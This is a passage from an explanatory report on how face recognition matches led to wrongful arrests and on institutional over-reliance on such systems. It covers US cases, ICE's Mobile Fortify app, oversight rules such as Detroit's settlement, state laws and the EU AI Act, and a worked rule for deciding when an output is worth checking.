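The defendants have said little about the lawsuit. Jacksonville Beach told the Florida Phoenix, in a report carried by News From The States, that it does not comment on pending litigation, and WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports the same answer from the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. The Jacksonville Beach police had earlier pointed out that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to proceed with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a local television station that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs Florida's shared face recognition system and was originally a defendant, said it was wrong to find probable cause solely because someone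 appeared in the results.

All sides seem to agree that a match is not enough for an arrest, but O'Connell had both a match and a witness who was completely sure.

### What the witness's choice was worth

A photo line-up contains one suspect and several *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent. Suppose the police suspect a man because someone saw his car outside the restaurant. If he is innocent, he is no more likely to resemble the culprit than the fillers are, so a witness would pick him only by chance. If she does pick him, the police have new evidence against him.

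A line-up works differently when the suspect comes from a face search. The software has searched perhaps millions of photographs for the faces most like the culprit's. An officer then looks for fillers who resemble the suspect, so that the suspect won't stand out. But the officer has far fewer faces to choose from, and the fillers resemble the culprit only through their resemblance to the suspect. So even an innocent suspect is likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up. A witness may then pick him because she remembers the culprit's face well.

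Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time if he is in the line-up. If the suspect is innocent, she picks him 5% of the time when the police found him through his car, but 40% of the time when they found him with software and he resembles the culprit. Her choice has a likelihood ratio of 12 in the first case (60 divided by 5) and only 1.5 in the second (60 divided by 40). In the invented police search described earlier, the top candidate was the culprit 45% of the time. If the witness picks that candidate, the probability that he is the culprit rises to just 55%. A detective who gives her choice the weight it would have in an ordinary line-up will think the probability is 91%.

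Dillon's lawyers are right that the manager's choice was not independent confirmation. But they also argue that it "merely repeats" the software's error, which would be true only if witnesses could not tell culprits from lookalikes at all, and some probably can. The manager's certainty should not have reassured anyone much, because the witnesses tested by Argueta and colleagues were more confident in their wrong choices when the lookalike came from a larger gallery.

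Taken as a whole, the manager's evidence also pointed away from Dillon. She knew the man as a regular customer, and she chose Dillon's photograph. If she was right on both counts, Dillon must have been regularly making a round trip of over 600 miles to eat at this McDonald's. O'Connell told the judge that the manager had chosen Dillon's photograph, but allegedly not that she knew the man as a regular.

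A second witness may add less support to a face match than one would expect. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car that turned out to be stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the sheriff's office ran a facial recognition search on footage from the car park where the sale took place and got an "85 percent match" to Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina. The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, both picked Richardson from a line-up. Richardson's time cards showed that he had been at work at the time, but he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

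Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the sheriff's office said that the software had only helped to develop a possible suspect and that it would be wrong to call it the deciding factor. This is a fair description of the procedure. Two brothers who had met the thief identified Richardson, and detectives have traditionally regarded that as strong evidence. But if Richardson looked like the thief, the resemblance could have misled both brothers in the same way, just as a blind person's app can misread the same label twice.

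Sometimes an officer confirms the match instead of a witness. According to Dillon's lawyers, officers confirmed the matches by eye before the arrests of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. In England, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a face search linked him to footage of the burglar. The force said its officers had also compared the pictures and thought he matched. An officer's confirmation adds even less than a witness's, because the officer never saw the culprit and is looking at the same two pictures that the software has already compared. Even passport staff and trained examiners make many mistakes when comparing faces this way.

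### Matches that travel

In several cases, the people who sought the arrest had not run the search. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 based on a match that another police force had passed to them. She spent about six months in jail. ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026), a commentary site, notes that Clearview, whose software was involved, tells users to treat its results as leads that need independent corroboration. As of August 2026, it was not publicly known whether the warrant application included this instruction.

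Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, became a suspect in a Maryland bank fraud through an even longer route. The bank's investigator sent out an alert, and somebody responded with her name. A letter from the ACLU (2026) quotes the memo the investigator then wrote to a county detective. The investigator wrote that face recognition software had "suggested" Williams as the suspect, and in the next sentence that a comparison of her arrest photographs with stills from the bank had "resulted in the identification of Williams".

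Both statements may have been sincere, since the investigator presumably looked at the pictures and thought they matched. But the detective received a conclusion from someone who had received a suggestion from someone else, and he could not tell from the memo's wording how good the original search was or who else it had returned. The "93%" score likewise passed from Walters's email to O'Connell's notes and into the warrant application without the quality of the picture, the size of the database or the names of the other candidates. If the judge had seen the phone photographs beside a list of other possible men, the number would probably have looked much less impressive.

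### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024, a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine legal news report in Diario Judicial on the court's ruling, gives the fullest account of what followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear still of the man's face through face recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer allegedly did not even hold a line-up. The pictures in the court file show two Black men with facial hair, but their heads, hair, features and skin tone differ.

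Kilmer swore that he had found the police photograph using investigative tools and that the two men matched. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, and he spent 15 days in custody before he got bail. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May because Osorio had shown that he was working in Nebraska when the man went to the bank.

Osorio sued Kilmer, who asked for a judgment in his favour before either side had gathered evidence. Kilmer relied partly on *qualified immunity*, a rule that protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Judge S. Chad Meredith denied the request on November 6, 2026. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated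 conclusion by AI". Kilmer had objected that no earlier case established this. Meredith found that earlier rulings against unreliable evidence and reckless false statements were enough to establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have known better even without them.

He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person he passes. When the answer is yes, the detective applies for a warrant and tells the court he used investigative tools.

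Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy. A random answer is no evidence at all, whereas a face match can be strong evidence and still leave the suspect more likely innocent than guilty, because the search covered so many people. But Meredith was objecting to unquestioning trust, and an officer who doesn't ask how reliable a tool is would trust a bad one just as readily. He also saw good reason to believe that no court would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he got Osorio's name.

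Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true, and he noted that the evidence might later justify giving Kilmer immunity.

It is also unclear how much the ruling would help someone whom a witness had picked out. Detroit police used face recognition on video from a petrol station, and the victim of a carjacking then chose Porcha Woodruff from a photo line-up. Police arrested Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for ten hours. Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the judge found that the officer was not immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled her out. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

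The two decisions are consistent if a line-up choice counts as corroboration. A detective could then satisfy Meredith's ruling by adding a line-up, even though the witness's choice may add very little evidence when software picked the suspect. Dillon may have a better chance than Woodruff did, because he alleges that O'Connell knew several facts that pointed to someone else and withheld them from the judge.

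### How many people this has happened to

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports that police in the United States are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested 15 people because of false matches. Dillon's lawyers say that in more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the innocent person from a photo line-up. The announcement's list of states does not include Kentucky, so Osorio is apparently a sixteenth.

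The true number is almost certainly higher, because cases can stay unknown for years. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, but his case did not become public until January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took nearly five years to become public.

Many suspects may never find out that software picked them. Kilmer's phrase about investigative tools would not have told Osorio much. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that by the time defence lawyers see the evidence, the case may rest on what police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession, with no mention of the search that led to it. Even a defendant who does find out may be unable to challenge the search. Willie Allen Lynch, whom police in Jacksonville arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015, maintained that the match was false. According to Dillon's lawyers, the software had assigned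 the match low confidence, and the detectives later conceded that they had never received the photographs of the other candidates. Lynch did not get enough information before his trial to challenge the search.

The known cases are also the ones that were easiest to disprove. Dillon, Richardson and Osorio could all show that they were at work, two of them hundreds of miles away in another state. An innocent man who lives a mile from the restaurant and spent the evening alone would have no such proof. The licence-plate cameras might well have recorded his car nearby, which would look like corroboration. He might even accept a plea bargain, and then nobody would count his arrest as wrongful.

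The error rate can't be estimated from sixteen cases, because there is no national record of how many searches American police run or how many lead to an arrest. At least 196 agencies had access to Florida's shared system alone in 2022. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be very few in a million searches, but most searches probably don't lead to an arrest. A more useful figure would be the share of arrests following a match in which the person was innocent, and calculating it would require someone to track what happened after each search.

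### The software or the investigation

Police who defend face recognition have two good arguments. One is that it solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. O'Connell had already tried booking photographs and the sex offender register, and a man who tries to lure a child out of a restaurant may try again. In an Ohio murder case, detectives who had used face recognition got a warrant to search the home of a man named Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that they found a gun they say is the murder weapon. If they are right, the gun is strong corroboration, because a resemblance to the murderer wouldn't explain why it was in Tolbert's home. But a trial judge excluded the gun because the detectives had not told the judge who issued the warrant about the face search, and prosecutors appealed.

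We can't say how often face recognition has solved a crime, for the same reason that we can't say how often it has led to a wrongful arrest. Police would have identified some of the suspects without it, and some of the arrests they count as successes may have been mistakes. But the software is accurate enough in tests that it must have helped police find the right person many times.

The other argument is that the wrongful arrests were failures of investigation and that the software merely supplied a lead. A case from Jacksonville strongly supports this. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket assistant manager, whom it calls Nick. Someone took his photographs from the internet and, posing as him, sent them to an undercover officer who was pretending to be a 13-year-old girl. Police used face recognition to identify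 the man in the photographs, apparently got the right name, and arrested Nick. He spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. A perfect algorithm would have led to the same arrest, because police treated a correct match as proof that Nick had sent the messages.

According to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, an officer in Reno, Nevada, testified that his arrest of a man named Killinger required corroboration, that there was none, and that the arrest should never have happened.

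In most of the cases, though, a poor investigation doesn't excuse the software's error. Dillon's arrest depended on both. Nobody in Jacksonville Beach would have had any reason to suspect a crab fisherman on the other side of the state without the false match. If the police had then requested McDonald's order records, they might have found the real culprit and would probably have left Dillon alone.

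The software also made the investigation's mistakes more likely. A tip from a neighbour would not have come with a score of 93%, and an innocent man named in one would probably not have looked enough like the culprit for the manager to be sure of him. A detective who treats a face match like any other lead and checks it with a line-up can therefore go badly wrong while following what used to be reasonable practice.

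Better algorithms will return fewer wrong people, but those people will tend to look more like the culprit. A witness's choice would then be even weaker evidence, and detectives would have more need of evidence that doesn't depend on faces, such as an order record or a phone's location.

The Jacksonville cases are also hard to blame on one careless officer. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon in October 2024, and in 2025 the sheriff publicly scorned anyone who would treat a face recognition hit as probable cause. In March 2026, police in North Carolina arrested Jalil Richardson on behalf of the same sheriff's office, after an 85% match and two photo line-ups.

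## Why institutions come to rely on recognition systems, and the rules meant to prevent it

An institution can rely on a recognition system more than its members would think justified, as the Jacksonville arrests and the police response at Kenwood High School suggest. Each person may act sensibly on what she has been told while the organisation acts on an output that nobody has checked properly. Training people to resist automation bias won't fix this on its own, because much of the problem lies in what the organisation buys, what information it passes on and what it punishes.

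### Mobile Fortify

In May 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which enforces immigration law inside the country, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which searches for a match. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reports that a match can bring up details including the person's name, nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 1.2 billion images, for the government databases behind the app.

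The agent therefore sees a legal status, although the software has only found a resemblance. The status is right only if the match is right and the record is up to date. An old visa file, for example, might not show that the person has since become a citizen.

In a late October 2025 statement reproduced by Common Dreams, Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

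The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which both agencies belong, has since described the app very differently. La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* quotes DHS as saying that the results are advisory and not the sole or main basis for enforcement. DHS also says that officers must confirm the results with other information.

Thompson is a political opponent of the administration and is relaying a conversation, so his account is weaker evidence than a written instruction to agents would be. But DHS's assurance is hard to reconcile with its own records, which list Mobile Fortify as "high-impact". Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) defines that category as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similar effects. DHS may have chosen the label out of caution, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated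 AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS removed the label from a visa database on the grounds that the outputs were not a principal basis for any decision, so it could have made the same argument here.

On October 30, 2025, ICE agents in Woodburn, Oregon, detained a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. According to testimony described in Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, an officer scanned her face and the search returned a "similar person", but he wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned someone else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports a CBP official's testimony that both names were wrong. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai noted that nothing short of fingerprinting would have given certainty.

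The officer's doubt was appropriate, but it doesn't seem to have helped her. ICE moved her to a detention centre in Washington State the same day and released her a few days later, after she went to court. The scan was not the only reason for her arrest. The judge's February 2026 injunction concerns a different failing, that agents arrested people without a warrant and without assessing whether each person was likely to escape. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

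Mother Jones (2026) interviewed Abdikafi Abdullahi, a US citizen whom agents surrounded in a Minneapolis airport car park in January 2026. He says the app brought up the profile of someone named Ali. The agents tried another scan, could not identify him and left. DHS would not answer questions about his account. If his account is accurate, the agents did not treat the first result as definitive, though the small crowd filming them may have influenced how they acted.

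DHS calls Mobile Fortify a lawful tool that supports "accurate" verification of identity and immigration status. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports officials' claim that the app has sped up arrests and led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. They may well be right, since agents might release a citizen without papers within a minute if the app finds her passport photograph. But DHS has not published an error rate, and agents had already used the app more than 100,000 times by early 2026. If it named the wrong person in one scan out of 200, there would have been more than 500 misidentifications.

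Thompson also said that ICE was using the app in ways its developers at CBP "never intended or tested". CBP adapted the app from technology for checking travellers at ports of entry. At an airport, CBP can compare a passenger with photographs of the few hundred people on her flight. But ICE told officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know, according to a leaked email described by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A false match rate that is harmless in a search of 300 photographs may produce many false matches in a search of 200 million.

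Pictures taken with a phone on the street are probably also worse. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, quotes NIST's warning that even border photographs are difficult for the software because of head angle, uneven light and cheap cameras. He expects these problems to be more common on the street.

The official records partly support Thompson. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives the app's purpose as confirming identities in the field, so this was an intended use by January 2026. But the entry describes the results as "possible matches" and states that ICE, whose officers make the arrests, did not train, test or evaluate the models behind them. CBP may have tested the models.

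### How reliance builds up

When several organisations share a system, each can assume that another has checked its accuracy. ICE, for example, could leave the testing to CBP, which owns the system they share, and CBP could point to the record of its vendor, the Japanese company NEC. The accuracy figures a buyer sees also tend to come from the vendor, or from a test with better pictures than the buyer will have. By the time the buyer could discover that the system performs worse than those figures suggest, it has spent the money and its managers have recommended the product, which gives them a reason to treat early mistakes as temporary.

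Results then lose their caveats as they pass from one office to another. In the arrests of Robert Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, people left the caveats out of emails and memos, but software can also remove them. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes a version of the app for police officers who work under ICE's authority. The officer takes a photograph and receives a text message with either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE.

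The reply is short for good reason, since a local officer probably shouldn't be able to browse federal immigration files. But it doesn't include a score or another candidate, so the officer has little basis for doubting the result. ICE has agreements with more than 1,100 local agencies, most of which have no say in how CBP sets the threshold.

Workload and targets discourage people from checking a system's results. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Suppose a team scans 20 people a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking everyone would take more than three hours, and each person cleared would mean one fewer arrest toward the target. A manager who counts arrests but not mistaken ones effectively rewards speed. Jovchevski and colleagues mention an extreme case from the war in Gaza, where Israeli analysts reportedly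 spent only a few seconds on some of the targets proposed by a system called Lavender.

Agents also risk being blamed for their decisions. If an agent releases a man whom the app has flagged, and the man later commits a crime, there is a record that the agent overrode the system. If the agent detains him and the match is wrong, the agent can say that he followed the result. Mistakenly releasing the man is therefore more dangerous for the agent's career, even though mistakenly detaining him may do the man more harm. The Canadian judges and lawyers who used software they didn't much trust were responding to similar incentives.

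Agencies often don't learn about the mistakes that could lead them to correct their reliance on a system. A correct match leads to a case under the right name, but when agents misidentify someone and then release them, there may be no case to reveal the error. When prosecutors drop charges, the analyst who ran the search may not find out. ICE keeps photographs from Mobile Fortify for 15 years, including those of citizens, so DHS could compare a sample of matches with later fingerprint results to estimate how often the app is wrong. In January 2026, DHS's inventory still listed monitoring and an appeal process as "in progress".

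The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, missed even obvious signs of error. According to a 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the system matched a single stored picture more than 900 times in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. No shoplifter could have visited them all, so anyone who looked at the alerts together would have known that something was wrong. But workers saw only the alerts for their own store.

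### Human review on paper

Institutions usually answer such worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one danger of this arrangement in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

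One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, which were the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish draws attention to the role of automation, which had left the pilots out of practice and then required them to take over at a very difficult moment.

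This is consistent with the idea that people follow a machine to avoid blame, because following the output protects an officer as long as nobody outside the agency hears about a mistake. If the mistake becomes public, the agency can say that its policy required her to check the output, so she is at risk whether she follows the system or overrides it.

Sometimes, though, the operator is at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking down instead of at the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so it seems unfair that only the driver was charged, but she still seems partly to blame. Elish's idea is a good reason to ask who else contributed, but it doesn't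 settle how to divide the blame. A sensible test is whether the person had the time, information and authority to stop the mistake. The Jacksonville Beach detective had all three, while an officer who gets a text message from ICE has much less.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do this as the policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it look acceptable to use tools that the government could not otherwise justify. An official can answer any complaint about a faulty algorithm by saying that it is only advisory. DHS's description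 of Mobile Fortify closely fits this pattern.

Green therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

One reply to Green is that human review is imperfect but still useful. In Edakoth's experiment, untrained people rejected about four in five of even the most convincing false matches. At Kenwood, the safety officials recognised a bag of crisps within two minutes. If an agency is going to use face recognition anyway, removing the reviewer would make matters worse. But Green mainly objects to treating the reviewer as a reason to adopt the tool, and this reply does not answer that objection. An agency that relies on reviewers can measure how many false matches they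 catch, and it is reasonable to expect it to do so before anyone's liberty depends on them.

A harder problem is that Green's remedy also depends on institutions. An agency that writes a careless policy on human review may write an equally careless justification, and elected representatives may approve it because the tool is popular. His proposal would at least produce a public document that critics could test. By contrast, DHS did not officially confirm that Mobile Fortify existed until agents had been using the app for about eight months.

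### "Investigative lead only"

The most common rule for face recognition in American policing is that a match is only an investigative lead, so officers must find other evidence before they arrest anyone. DHS adopted a similar rule in 2023, which said that face recognition "may not be used as the sole basis" for enforcement actions (quoted in a coalition letter from the privacy group EPIC, 2025). DHS removed the policy from its website in 2025, and Mother Jones reported the following March that the department had not published a replacement.

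Two arrests in Detroit show how little such a rule can achieve. A face search wrongly linked Robert Williams to a shop's security video. The search report carried a warning in capital letters that it was neither a positive identification nor probable cause for arrest. A detective put Williams's picture in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. In January 2020, police arrested Williams in front of his family for stealing watches. The city's formal "lead only" policy was more than three years old when Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023.

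Detroit is not unusual. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of those departments had policies that required corroboration.

The policies may still be useful despite these cases, since a detective who follows the rule, looks into a match and drops it makes no arrest for a journalist to discover. But the cases do reveal two weaknesses. Officers can ignore the rule, which usually doesn't invalidate the arrest. They can also follow it with evidence that adds very little, and this is probably the harder problem to fix. A detective who shows the match to a witness may sincerely believe she has corroborated it, because she has done more than read the search result. The rule's usual wording includes no warning that the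 line-up is already weaker because the software chose a lookalike.

### Detroit's settlement and the state laws

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit settled, agreeing to pay $300,000 and follow rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They may not put the matched person in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

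This rule is much better than a bare "lead only" policy because it closes the gap that allowed police to wrongly arrest Williams and Woodruff. Under the same rule, police in Jacksonville Beach would have needed something like the restaurant's order records before they showed anyone Dillon's photograph. The drawback is that some guilty people will go free when the only other evidence is a witness who might have recognised them. It is hard to tell how well the rules work because Detroit had only three publicly known wrongful arrests from face matches between 2019 and 2023. Even several years without another would be only modest evidence of improvement.

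State laws vary. Under a Maryland law that took effect in October 2024, police may use face recognition only for certain crimes, and a match can't establish probable cause without independently obtained supporting evidence. The value of that requirement will depend on whether judges regard a line-up held after the match as independent. Prosecutors must also tell defendants that police used face recognition and which systems and databases they searched. This would have helped Willie Allen Lynch, who could not learn enough to challenge his match before trial. However, disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, and it may never help a defendant who accepts an early plea bargain.

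Virginia took a different approach in 2022, limiting its police to algorithms that find at least 98% of the right people in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. The 98% minimum limits missed matches but not false ones. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of British police software, the software met that minimum at several threshold settings, but false matches were far more common at some settings than at others. A buyer could easily mistake the legal minimum for a guarantee that 98% of matches are right.

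Virginia also forbids police to use a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause. The rule is clearly meant to make detectives find other evidence. But that evidence may be a witness's choice from a line-up, and if the application doesn't mention the search that led police to the suspect, the judge can't know that the choice deserves less weight than usual. It would be safer to make detectives disclose the match and forbid judges to treat it as probable cause on its own.

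### Two reviewers in Europe and a deadline in Washington

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's outputs automatically or too much. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many uses of biometric identification. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, override their outputs and "remain aware" of automation bias.

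Awareness alone may achieve little. In Naser's face search experiment, people who were told to ignore the similarity percentages did no better than the rest. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

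How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. In Edakoth's experiment, people accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. If two reviewers erred independently, both would accept only about 4%. If the same lookalikes fool nearly everyone, the figure would stay close to 21%. The real figure presumably lies between the two. It will be higher if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the match, so it matters a lot that the two work separately. Even then, two reviews of the same pair of faces can't replace evidence of where the suspect was.

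The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if requiring two reviewers would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty. Article 26 separately imposes something close to a legally binding "lead only" policy on police by prohibiting decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images.

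Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2, 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months' experience with it by now.

The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to have minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or "safely discontinue" the system. In January, DHS marked all these safeguards as in progress in its inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, although agents had been using the app since the previous May.

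DHS published an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline. FedScoop reports that DHS had generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact systems, but some entries lost detail. ICE reclassified its licence-plate reader as a pilot, which exempts it from the minimum safeguards under certain conditions, and deleted the fields describing those safeguards. CBP decided that an identity app for travellers was not high-impact and removed the safeguards it had listed from the entry. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had been happening with the incomplete systems between April and July.

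The required inventory did give the public its first official confirmation of Mobile Fortify, and it named NEC as the vendor. But the same department runs the system, decides whether it is high-impact and reports on whether the safeguards exist. Without outside inspection, it's difficult to know whether those reports are accurate.

### False claims, local tests and liability

Some rules apply to the companies that make or use recognition systems. In November 2024, the FTC acted against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, for allegedly misleading customers about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. The settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts and barred the company from making unsupported claims. A week later, the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of racial and gender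 bias. IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used pictures of only about 100,000 people.

Such cases address over-reliance that begins when an institution buys a system, before any officer or guard has seen an alert. They should make other vendors more careful. But the FTC can investigate only a few companies, and it usually does so after customers have bought the product. A vendor can also mislead without saying anything false, by advertising an excellent result from a test whose images don't resemble those from the customer's cameras.

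The Rite Aid case went further because it concerned the company that used the system. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy, stored poor-quality pictures, barely trained its staff and did not track false matches. Workers followed customers around shops, searched them and called the police. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that it had ended years before. It closed its last shops in 2025, so the ban no longer matters much. The complaint is still useful as a list of what a careful buyer should do, although the FTC has no such power over police departments.

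A 2020 Washington State law requires public agencies to test a face recognition service in operational conditions before they use it for decisions with significant effects on people. The rule is sensible because accuracy changes so much with the camera and the size of the gallery, but it is hard to meet. To measure a false match rate of one in 1,000 searches with any confidence, an agency needs several thousand searches with known answers, which a small police force is unlikely to have. A shared test with pictures from several forces' cameras would be more practical. An agency should also test the people who review the matches, because a hurried reviewer can lead to a wrongful arrest even when the software is good.

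Liability could give everyone in the chain a reason to be careful, but it now falls unevenly. Vendors often disclaim it. According to the FTC, one of Rite Aid's suppliers did not promise in its contract that its face recognition was accurate. A new EU directive on product liability expressly covers software sold from December 9, 2026. However, it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, and a wrongful arrest often causes none of these. In the United States, individual officers can claim qualified immunity, although the Kentucky ruling suggests that it won't always protect those who rely on a match alone.

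Suing an American city is also difficult. Under federal civil rights law, someone whose rights an officer violated must show that a city policy or custom, or a serious failure to train officers, caused the violation. A city with a written "lead only" policy can argue that the officer broke the rules, so the policy may protect the city in court even if it did nothing to prevent the arrest.

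## How much checking an output deserves

Most of these laws and policies require somebody to check an output, but few address how good the check is or whether it is worth making. Someone who opened every doorbell picture would waste a lot of time, and she might occasionally reject a correct answer. A short calculation can turn calibrated scepticism into a rule she could apply.

### The rule

Suppose someone will act on an output unless a check gives her a reason not to. Whether she should check depends on six quantities:

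- *p* is the chance that the output is right. For an alert, this is the positive predictive value where the system is in use, not the score.
- *L* is the harm of acting on a wrong output.
- *c* is the cost of the check, including any delay.
- *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the check catches.
- *e* is the share of correct outputs that the check wrongly overturns.
- *M* is the harm of overturning a correct output.

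If she doesn't check, the expected harm is (1 − p)L. If she does, she pays c, still acts on the errors that the check misses, and sometimes rejects a correct output. Her expected harm is then c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L + e·p·M. Checking is better when this total is smaller than (1 − p)L, which simplifies to:

**d(1 − p)L > c + e·p·M**

The left side is the harm the check prevents. The right side is the burden of doing the check, including the new mistakes it introduces. Both sides have to be in the same unit, and L has to include harm to other people. A detective spends her own afternoon on a check, but the suspect could go to jail if she skips it, so she will check too little if she considers only the consequences for herself.

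### A parcel, a gun and a face

The three cases below use the predictive values worked out earlier for invented systems, and the other numbers are invented too.

About 83% of the doorbell's parcel alerts are right. Suppose the owner would drive home to collect the parcel, and a wasted trip takes 40 minutes. Opening the picture takes ten seconds and reveals 80% of false alerts. In 2% of cases with a real parcel, she wrongly decides that nothing is there. Somebody may then steal it, a risk she considers as bad as losing 30 minutes. Opening the picture saves her about 5.6 minutes on average and loses her about 0.7, so she should open it. But if she will be home at six anyway, a false alert causes only a moment's disappointment, perhaps as bad as losing ten seconds. Checking would then save 1.4 seconds on average and take ten, so it isn't worthwhile, even though the alert is just as reliable.

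Only about 1% of the weapon alerts are right. Suppose a reviewer who looks at the picture recognises 95% of harmless objects and wrongly dismisses 2% of real guns. For every 10,000 alerts, the review would prevent armed police from confronting an innocent student about 9,400 times, and would dismiss about two real guns. Ignoring the reviewer's time and the harm of delaying the police when the gun is real, looking first is better unless dismissing a real gun is more than about 4,700 times as bad as a needless armed response. Some people may think it is. Even then, it would be more sensible to reduce wrong dismissals by letting reviewers dismiss an alert only when they can tell what the object is than to send the police without looking.

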